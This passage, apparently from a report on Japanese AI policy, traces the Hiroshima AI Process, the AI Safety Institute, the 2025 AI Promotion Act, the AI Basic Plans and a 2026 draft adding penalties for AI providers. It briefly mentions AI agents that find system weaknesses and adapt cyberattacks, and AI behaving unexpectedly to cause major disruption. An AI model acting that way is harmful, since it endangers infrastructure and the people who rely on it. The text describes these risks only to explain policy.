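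On 8 June the ministers of the Promotion Council approved the Tentative Summary by circulation, without meeting, along with that year's draft Integrated Innovation Strategy and two papers on research subsidies, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. The Council still gave formal approval, but the experts and Murai's officials had already done the work.

### Two uses of existing law

Regulators could act on some of the risks without a new law. On 2 June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, announced that it had warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data, such as medical histories, for training without people's consent. It also told the company to explain in Japanese why it used personal data. The commission did not announce a breach of the law, but it left open the possibility of further action.

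Copyright was harder to address because Japanese law was already unusually permissive toward AI developers. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use works for purposes other than enjoying what they express, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. This exception covers much AI training. In March 2024 an expert panel at the Agency for Cultural Affairs published non-binding guidance on its limits. Under the guidance, the exception does not protect, for example, a developer who trains a model to reproduce the creative expression in particular works, or one who copies a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

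### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit in May, G7 leaders agreed to set up the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss generative AI. Officials planned to hold the first working meeting on 30 May (Komiya, *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*, 2023).

On 30 October the G7 leaders endorsed eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop the most advanced AI, and a voluntary code of conduct that explains how to apply them. The code asks a developer to:

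- look for dangers before release, including by having testers attack the system, and keep watching for misuse afterwards
- publish what the system can do, what it can't do and where it should not be used
- share information about incidents and protect the model from theft
- help people recognise AI-made content, for instance with watermarks
- protect personal data and intellectual property

The remaining points cover internal risk policies, safety research, technical standards and using AI to address global problems. In December 2023 the G7 extended the principles, where relevant, to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, and added a principle on responsible use.

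The code had no method for checking compliance, so the OECD developed a reporting system, which opened in February 2025. Organisations answer standard questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round. Outsiders can now compare what developers say they do, but the OECD does not audit the developers.

Ichikawa argues that Japan is interested in such agreements because it can't impose standards through its companies, as the United States can, or through its market, as the European Union can. It therefore tries to make different countries' rules compatible. He also argues that Japan cares more about this than about reducing risks at home. The Tentative Summary partly supports him, because it lists international rule-making first among its basic principles. But most of its section on risks concerns harms to people in Japan, and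 most of the measures it proposes are domestic.

### Guidelines for business and the AI Safety Institute

Japan's communications and industry ministries had issued separate AI guidelines for companies. According to Ichikawa, the AI Strategy Council instructed the two ministries in June 2023 to combine and update them. The council discussed an outline in September, as the agenda of its fifth meeting (2023) shows. In November it took up the draft alongside the G7 leaders' statement, and that meeting's agenda (2023) also included how to ensure that companies complied.

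The ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and version 1.1 in March 2025. The guidelines are not legally binding and keep the industry ministry's agile governance cycle. They set out ten principles, based on the Social Principles, and divide responsibilities among companies that develop AI, companies that build it into a service and companies that use it in their business. Under the guidelines, developers of the most advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima code.

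The AI Safety Institute studies and promotes the methods of evaluating AI safety that such guidance depends on, but it has no power to approve or ban a system. Japan announced it in December 2023, a month after Britain and the United States announced theirs. It opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry, with Akiko Murakami as director. In September 2024 it published guides to safety evaluation and to testing by simulated attack.

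Suppose a company trains a large model and sells it to a firm that makes hospital software. Under the Hiroshima code, the developer tests the model before release and publishes its limits. Under the Guidelines for Business, the developer passes this information to the software firm, the software firm checks that its product is suitable for hospitals, and the hospital uses it within those limits. The institute's guides help with the tests, which the developer can describe in its report to the OECD. All these steps are voluntary.

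All these arrangements have continued. After parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025, the Cabinet Office set out plans in *今後のAI政策の進め方* for further work through both the Hiroshima Process and the institute. It also proposed to clarify how the existing guidelines related to new ones under the Act.

### Public money for models and computing

The industry ministry's main programme for generative AI is GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which began in February 2024. It helps developers obtain computing power, work with organisations that hold useful data and learn from one another (Tsuruoka, *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, 2025). In November 2024, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, Kishida's successor, announced a much larger framework of more than 10 trillion yen in public support for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030. That total includes chip factories, so it is a poor measure of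 spending on AI itself.

### The turn towards a law

In February 2024 the LDP's project team made the first proposal for a binding law, an outline of a basic law for "responsible AI". The government would designate the developers of the largest and most capable models. These developers would have to test their models for safety, share information about risks, tell users when content came from AI, and report to the state on their compliance. Those that failed to comply could face penalties. The team left the detailed standards to companies and industry bodies to try to keep some of the flexibility of soft law.

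Ichikawa doubts that the team's main aim was to protect people in Japan. He thinks it wanted to avoid criticism for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world, at a time when the European Union and the United States were both considering rules. Whatever the motive, the duties would have given the government information that it could otherwise only request.

By April, the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) was calling for voluntary measures backed by "the minimum necessary" binding law. It also described the party's 2023 paper as "Japan's AI Big Bang" and reported that most of its proposals were complete or under way. Later white papers focused more on using AI. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) proposes redesigning industry, government and daily life around it.

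In May 2024, the AI Strategy Council considered a paper on how to regulate AI, according to the minutes of its ninth meeting (2024). The Integrated Innovation Strategy adopted in June called for further study, and in July the council created the AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会). *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) records that the council approved the draft by circulation, without changes. Matsuo chaired the new group as well, with Murakami as his deputy. The other twelve members included lawyers, academics, people from Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, and a consumer adviser.

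Kishida opened the first meeting on 2 August by asking the group to consider whether Japan needed a law. He set four principles: reduce risks while promoting innovation, keep the rules flexible, follow international guidelines, and ensure that the government buys and uses AI properly, according to Jiji Press's *AI法規制で初会合 岸田首相「世界リードする議論を」* (2024). The group planned to report in the autumn, as the Japan Science and Technology Agency noted in *Toward safe and reliable AI* (2024).

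Officials were drafting a bill before the report was ready. In November 2024 the Cabinet Office prepared a briefing for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks the government's bills, on a law to promote AI research and use. The briefing already contained the main parts of the later Act, including basic principles, a national strategy and a headquarters to carry it out, though the names of the strategy and headquarters were still blank. The group had been meeting since August, so the officials may have been following its discussions, but they may equally have been steering them, since the Cabinet Office also ran the group's secretariat and the meetings were closed to the public.

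The study group and the AI Strategy Council approved the interim report on 26 December 2024, and the government then asked the public for comments. A half-hour joint meeting on 4 February 2025 preceded the final version that month. The report recommended a law without the LDP team's special duties for large developers. Its reasoning appears in Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024):

- Too much regulation could hold back innovation, so the state should impose legal duties only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily.
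- Risks were growing, and after a serious incident the government should be able to find the cause and give guidance. It needed a legal basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad to provide information.
- One body should direct policy from research through to use, and the law should provide for both that body and a national strategy.

The second reason concerned a problem the AI Strategy Council had noticed in 2023, that officials could not easily check what developers told them. A legal basis was a modest remedy because, although it makes a request harder to ignore, without a penalty the government still depends on the company's cooperation. A foreign developer with little business in Japan has the least to lose by refusing. The LDP draft would have given officials more leverage over the developers whose systems were hardest to inspect, but it would also have required them to decide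 which models were dangerous enough to designate while the models were changing quickly.

Ichikawa notes that governments around the world moved towards promoting innovation in early 2025, as Donald Trump began his second term. That shift can't explain the choice of the lighter law, because the officials' draft and the December report both came before Trump took office, though it may have made the law easier to defend. On 26 December Ishiba had already told ministers to prepare the bill and promised a headquarters made up of the whole Cabinet.

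## The AI law, the Prime Minister's headquarters and the council's remaining role, 2025 and 2026

### The AI Promotion Act

Ishiba's Cabinet approved the AI bill on 28 February 2025 and sent it to the Diet, Japan's parliament, which passed it on 28 May. The law took effect on 4 June, except for some provisions, including those on the new headquarters, which took effect on 1 September. The lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka notes in *AI新法を読み解く* (2025) that the law has only 28 articles. Ten of them deal with the headquarters, according to the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

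Under the Act's opening principles, Japan should keep its own ability to research and develop AI because the technology matters to both the economy and national security. The government should also plan for everything from basic research to everyday use, make AI transparent enough for people to use it properly, and take a leading part in international cooperation. The Cabinet Office's outline also lists duties for national and local government, research institutions, businesses and the public. The national government must adopt an AI Basic Plan and write guidelines in line with international norms.

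Two articles matter most to companies. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI must cooperate with national and local policy. Under Article 16, the government must collect information on AI and analyse cases in which its use for a wrongful purpose or in an inappropriate way has infringed people's rights. Officials may then give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". Neither article carries a penalty, as the news site 日本時事新聞 points out in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). A supplementary article requires the government to review how the law is working and change it if necessary.

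The Act does not mention foreign companies, although they supply most of the AI that worries officials. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, discussions in the Diet made clear that the government expected the law to apply to them too. Both houses also adopted supplementary resolutions, which are non-binding requests to the government. The Cabinet Office publishes them alongside the Act.

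### Is the law too weak?

The government responds to this criticism by saying that the Act was always meant to work alongside other laws. The Cabinet Office describes it as an addition to the criminal code and industry-specific laws. A fraudster who clones someone's voice is still committing fraud, and a hospital that uses AI must still follow medical law. On this view, a general AI law with penalties would mostly repeat existing rules.

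That works fairly well for people who misuse AI, but less well for the companies that build it. The government's advisers discussed the problem in October 2026, in a meeting whose minutes don't name the speakers. One said that Article 16 worked in some places but not others. Others pointed out that it applies only after someone's rights have been infringed, so officials may have no basis for demanding a report when harm is likely but has not yet happened. Industry laws also deal mainly with how people use AI, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

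The following month, the advisers reported in their draft proposals that some companies had refused to cooperate with government investigations under Article 16. The draft doesn't name the companies or the investigations, according to 日本時事新聞. Because the law relied on cooperation, such refusals were an obvious risk, and they emerged in little more than a year.

### The AI Strategic Headquarters

The AI Strategic Headquarters (人工知能戦略本部) first met in September 2025. Its members are the whole Cabinet, almost the same people as on the Promotion Council.

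| | Promotion Council | AI Strategic Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Cabinet decision and Prime Minister's document of 2018 | AI Promotion Act of 2025 |
| Chair | Chief Cabinet Secretary | Prime Minister |
| Members | All ministers except the Prime Minister | All ministers |
| Subject | Science and innovation, including AI | AI |
| Main document | Draft of the yearly Integrated Innovation Strategy | Draft of the AI Basic Plan |
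| Power over ministries | Coordinates them | Asks them and other public bodies to cooperate |
| How to abolish it | The government can do so alone | The Diet must change the law |

The headquarters and the council differ less in their powers than in their rank. The council's strategy and the headquarters' plan both need Cabinet approval. The headquarters' main advantage is that the Prime Minister chairs it. A ministry that resists the Chief Cabinet Secretary, who chairs the council, can still try to persuade the Prime Minister, but it cannot appeal to anyone above the Prime Minister. The headquarters is also harder for a later government to neglect, because the Act requires a plan and names the body responsible.

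Experts still do much of the preparation. The Act provides for an expert panel (人工知能戦略専門調査会), which first met on 19 September 2025. The Cabinet Office's minutes list sixteen members, with Yutaka Matsuo as chair. They include all eight original members of the AI Strategy Council and at least four others who had served on the AI Institutional Study Group, among them Akiko Murakami of the AI Safety Institute. The newcomers include Ren Ito of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that develops AI models.

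The panel in effect replaced the AI Strategy Council, whose main task had ended with its February 2025 report. Matsuo and his colleagues kept doing similar work, but now advised a body under the Prime Minister instead of one under the Promotion Council.

### The first AI Basic Plan

The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. By then Sanae Takaichi had succeeded Ishiba as Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) admits that people in Japan do not yet use AI much in daily life or work, and that investment lags behind even some smaller economies. Its aim is to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It has four lines of policy, which the second plan kept:

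1. **Adopt AI:** use it widely, starting with the government itself, and share the data that makes it more useful.
2. **Create AI:** develop Japan's own capacity, from data centres and chips to models and applications.
3. **Enhance AI trustworthiness:** set rules and standards at home and help to write them abroad.
4. **Collaborate with AI:** prepare workers, schools and institutions for a society that depends on it.

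The order reflects an argument that Japan can catch up by using AI in hospitals, factories and public offices. This use generates data and shows developers what people need. Companies can then build better products that more people will want to use. Kitano's group had made a similar case to companies in 2022.

The plan also lists the ministries responsible for each measure and marks the one in charge, which the main text of AI Strategy 2022 did not do. For example, it assigns the privacy regulator to prepare a bill on when developers need people's consent to use their data for AI.

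The plan still refers to the Promotion Council's best-known decision, the Social Principles of 29 March 2019. The first of the plan's three principles is to promote innovation while reducing risks, to achieve the human-centred society described in the Social Principles. The English translation credits the Social Principles to a "Strategic Headquarters for the Promotion of Science, Technology and Innovation", which can only mean the Promotion Council.

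### What changed in seven months

The headquarters approved a draft of the second plan on 10 July 2026, and the Cabinet adopted it four days later. In June the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, had complained that the government allowed less than a week for comments, and the group asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the guidelines under the Act. The government did not have to consult at this stage, but a plan meant to change how every organisation in the country works would have benefited from more time for comments.

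The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) attributes the early replacement of the first plan to the rise of agentic AI, systems that plan, act, check the results and try again. The first plan had mentioned AI agents as one of several new technologies, but the second treats them as the main reason to reorganise government and business, which it calls AI transformation, or AX. It also adds a fourth principle, that organisations should try things and learn from the results without insisting on being right the first time.

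The government had acted quickly on some of the first plan's promises. Its GENAI system now gave officials access to generative AI, as part of a programme for 180,000 employees. But the government also acknowledged in the second plan that by 2025 the gap in AI use and private investment between Japan and other growing countries had widened. Use was still uneven. In October, officials gave the expert panel figures showing that only 8.9 per cent of the medical, care and welfare sector and 12.4 per cent of logistics and transport had introduced or used generative AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

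The second plan gives much more attention to dependence on foreign suppliers. The first already aimed to make Japan more autonomous and reduce what it paid foreign firms for digital services. The second calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning that Japan should be able to choose and run the AI it needs without relying too heavily on one country or company. Japan would divide the work with friendly countries rather than make everything itself, while strengthening its position in chips, equipment and materials so that others depend on it too. The phrase had appeared two months earlier in the LDP's white paper, which proposed moving from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty".

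The government is betting on two kinds of AI. "Vertical AI" serves one industry or type of work and learns from its data, including the unwritten knowledge of experienced staff. "Physical AI" controls robots, vehicles and other machines. Both continue AI Strategy 2019's focus on "real-world" industries. This makes sensible use of Japan's strengths, though by 2026 foreign developers had entered the field too.

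The second plan also gives cyberattacks more attention than the first, which only included them in a list of risks. It describes AI agents that find weaknesses in a computer system, work out how to attack it and adjust the attack as they go. The government's response, Project YATA-Shield, includes measures for operators of critical infrastructure and better ways to find and repair weaknesses. Under the plan, organisations should also use advanced AI for their own defence.

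The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) gives the AI Safety Institute a larger role in this. The institute is to develop the technical ability to evaluate models and test their safeguards, and to share information in a crisis. Officials are then to use its results to change policy and rules. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi said at the July meeting that the government itself should be able to evaluate advanced AI, and promised to strengthen the institute and review the AI Promotion Act for that purpose. Until then, much of Japan's approach had depended on what developers chose to disclose about their own systems.

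The summary says that the government will update the plan every year for the foreseeable future and use indicators to measure progress. In October the expert panel decided to form a working group on those indicators. Indicators that track how many people use AI and what they gain from it would improve on the earlier reviews, which counted completed measures.

### Adding penalties

Another working group, led by the law professor Joji Shishido, began studying changes to the Act on 28 October 2026. At its second meeting, on 11 November, the group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A week later, its members considered circulated draft proposals without meeting.

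Anthropic supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models and said that voluntary efforts were not enough. It also wanted several countries to accept the same safety evaluation and the same report. Google opposed requirements that companies would have to meet before releasing a model, and wanted incident reporting limited to cases such as serious actual harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that rules that did not apply to foreign suppliers would burden only domestic ones. The draft adopted much of what the companies all requested, including protection for trade secrets and consistency with foreign law.

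Under the draft, the rules would cover providers whose AI is capable enough to play a central part in serious harm. The draft has in mind cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and major disruption caused by AI behaving unexpectedly. A foreign provider would be covered if people in Japan used its service to a certain extent. The system would work in steps:

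1. The provider takes measures to keep its AI safe.
2. It reports serious harm to the government and answers official requests for information.
3. If its precautions are inadequate, the government recommends improvements.
4. If necessary, the government orders the provider to act.
5. A provider that breaks its reporting duties or disobeys an order faces a penalty.

If a criminal used a foreign company's model to shut down a Japanese power supplier today, officials could ask the company what happened, but it could refuse without being punished. The draft would make refusal an offence, though the company would not face a penalty merely because its safeguards had failed. The working group calls these penalties "indirect" because they punish defiance of the government rather than the way a company develops or uses AI. A hospital or shop that built the model into its own service would probably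 not have the same duties, because the draft puts the main responsibility on the original provider.

On 27 November, officials presented an outline of the bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that it would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government wanted to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, but Jiji gave no date. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, mentions on-site inspections and gives maximum penalties of 100 million yen, or about $628,000, for businesses that disobey orders and a year in prison for individuals. The draft of 18 November had contained no amounts, so these figures need to be confirmed against the bill.

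If Faisal's figures are right, the fines would be modest. The working group's comparison gives a maximum civil penalty of $1 million under US state laws such as California's. In the European Union the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide sales. A public order from the Japanese government might matter more to a large developer than the fine.

The group also had to decide which models to cover. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the US state laws start at 10²⁶. One member of the Japanese group expected the computing needed to fall, and wanted to also test what models could do. Testing would target dangerous abilities more directly, but the government would need skilled evaluators before it could tell a company whether the law applied to it. That is probably why the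 draft also proposes to expand the AI Safety Institute's role in law.

These proposals are closer to the LDP's 2024 draft than to the Act that parliament passed. They should help the government deal with companies that refuse to answer, which is the problem it has actually faced. Orders would still be hard to enforce against companies with no office or staff in Japan.

### The AI and Digital Reform council

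While the headquarters worked on AI policy, the Cabinet created the AI and Digital Reform council (AI・デジタル改革推進会議) on 20 October 2026 to change the rules and institutions that hindered the use of AI. The council took over from one on digital reform formed in 2023. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara and Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for AI and digital reform, co-chair it. Its ten outside experts include Matsuo and Shishido.

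The first meeting, on 22 October, lasted thirty minutes. According to 日本時事新聞, Kihara asked for a clear picture of government, industry and daily life in 2030, a set of reform principles, and a plan for introducing AI quickly where workers are scarce, all by the end of the year. He also told Furukawa to review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen the AI Safety Institute, but gave no deadline for either.

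Much of the council's work concerns rules written for people. Health officials were considering whether one doctor could read certain screening images instead of two, if accuracy did not suffer. The council's discussion paper also covers which tasks AI may do in professions that legally require a licence, and what happens when an AI agent makes a contract its user did not intend. A separate panel of experts took up both issues on 24 November. By early December the government planned to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules (Ziegler 2026, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*).

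The council's findings are supposed to feed into the next AI Basic Plan, so its job differs from that of the headquarters, but the two overlap, particularly on the revision of the Act. At the first meeting, the experts asked the government, among other things, to clarify who was in charge of regulation, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). Japan had by then created by law the single command post that Anzai wanted in 2018, but experts could still be unsure who was responsible.

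AI was also becoming part of security policy. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), in late November the government planned to declare that Japan would become the leading AI nation after the United States and China, and to call for less reliance on foreign AI. Both statements were to go into the three main national security documents, which it was revising by the end of the year.

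### What the Promotion Council still does

The Promotion Council still approves the draft Integrated Innovation Strategy each year, but its ministers often do so without meeting. They held at least four of the seven sessions from the 18th to the 24th by circulation (the 18th, 19th, 23rd and 24th). They approved the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2026 at the 24th session on 14 July, the same day the Cabinet adopted the second AI Basic Plan.

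Until 2025, the yearly strategy was an important document for AI policy. AI rose from one priority among several in 2018 to one of three basic technologies in 2019. By 2025, the strategy's AI section had seven headings, according to slides by Science Minister Minoru Kiuchi: research, shared facilities, use, proper conduct, people and education, studies of AI and its effects, and international cooperation. Most corresponded to measures in the AI Promotion Act, which the Diet had just passed. The measures included appointing a chief AI officer in every ministry and collecting information on how the largest technology companies keep their systems safe.

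For a few months, the 2025 strategy partly served as the government's AI plan because no separate plan existed yet. The 2026 strategy did not need to, since the government's detailed AI programme now belongs in the Basic Plan, which the law requires and the headquarters drafts. The yearly strategy can still connect AI with research funding, universities and other technologies, but it is no longer the main document on AI policy.

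Formally, the Promotion Council also coordinates the headquarters. It is hard to see how this would work in a dispute, because the Chief Cabinet Secretary would be coordinating a body led by the Prime Minister, and the same ministers sit on both. The arrangement makes more sense as a way to keep AI policy consistent with the other fields the Promotion Council covers, and officials can do most of that work without calling the ministers together.
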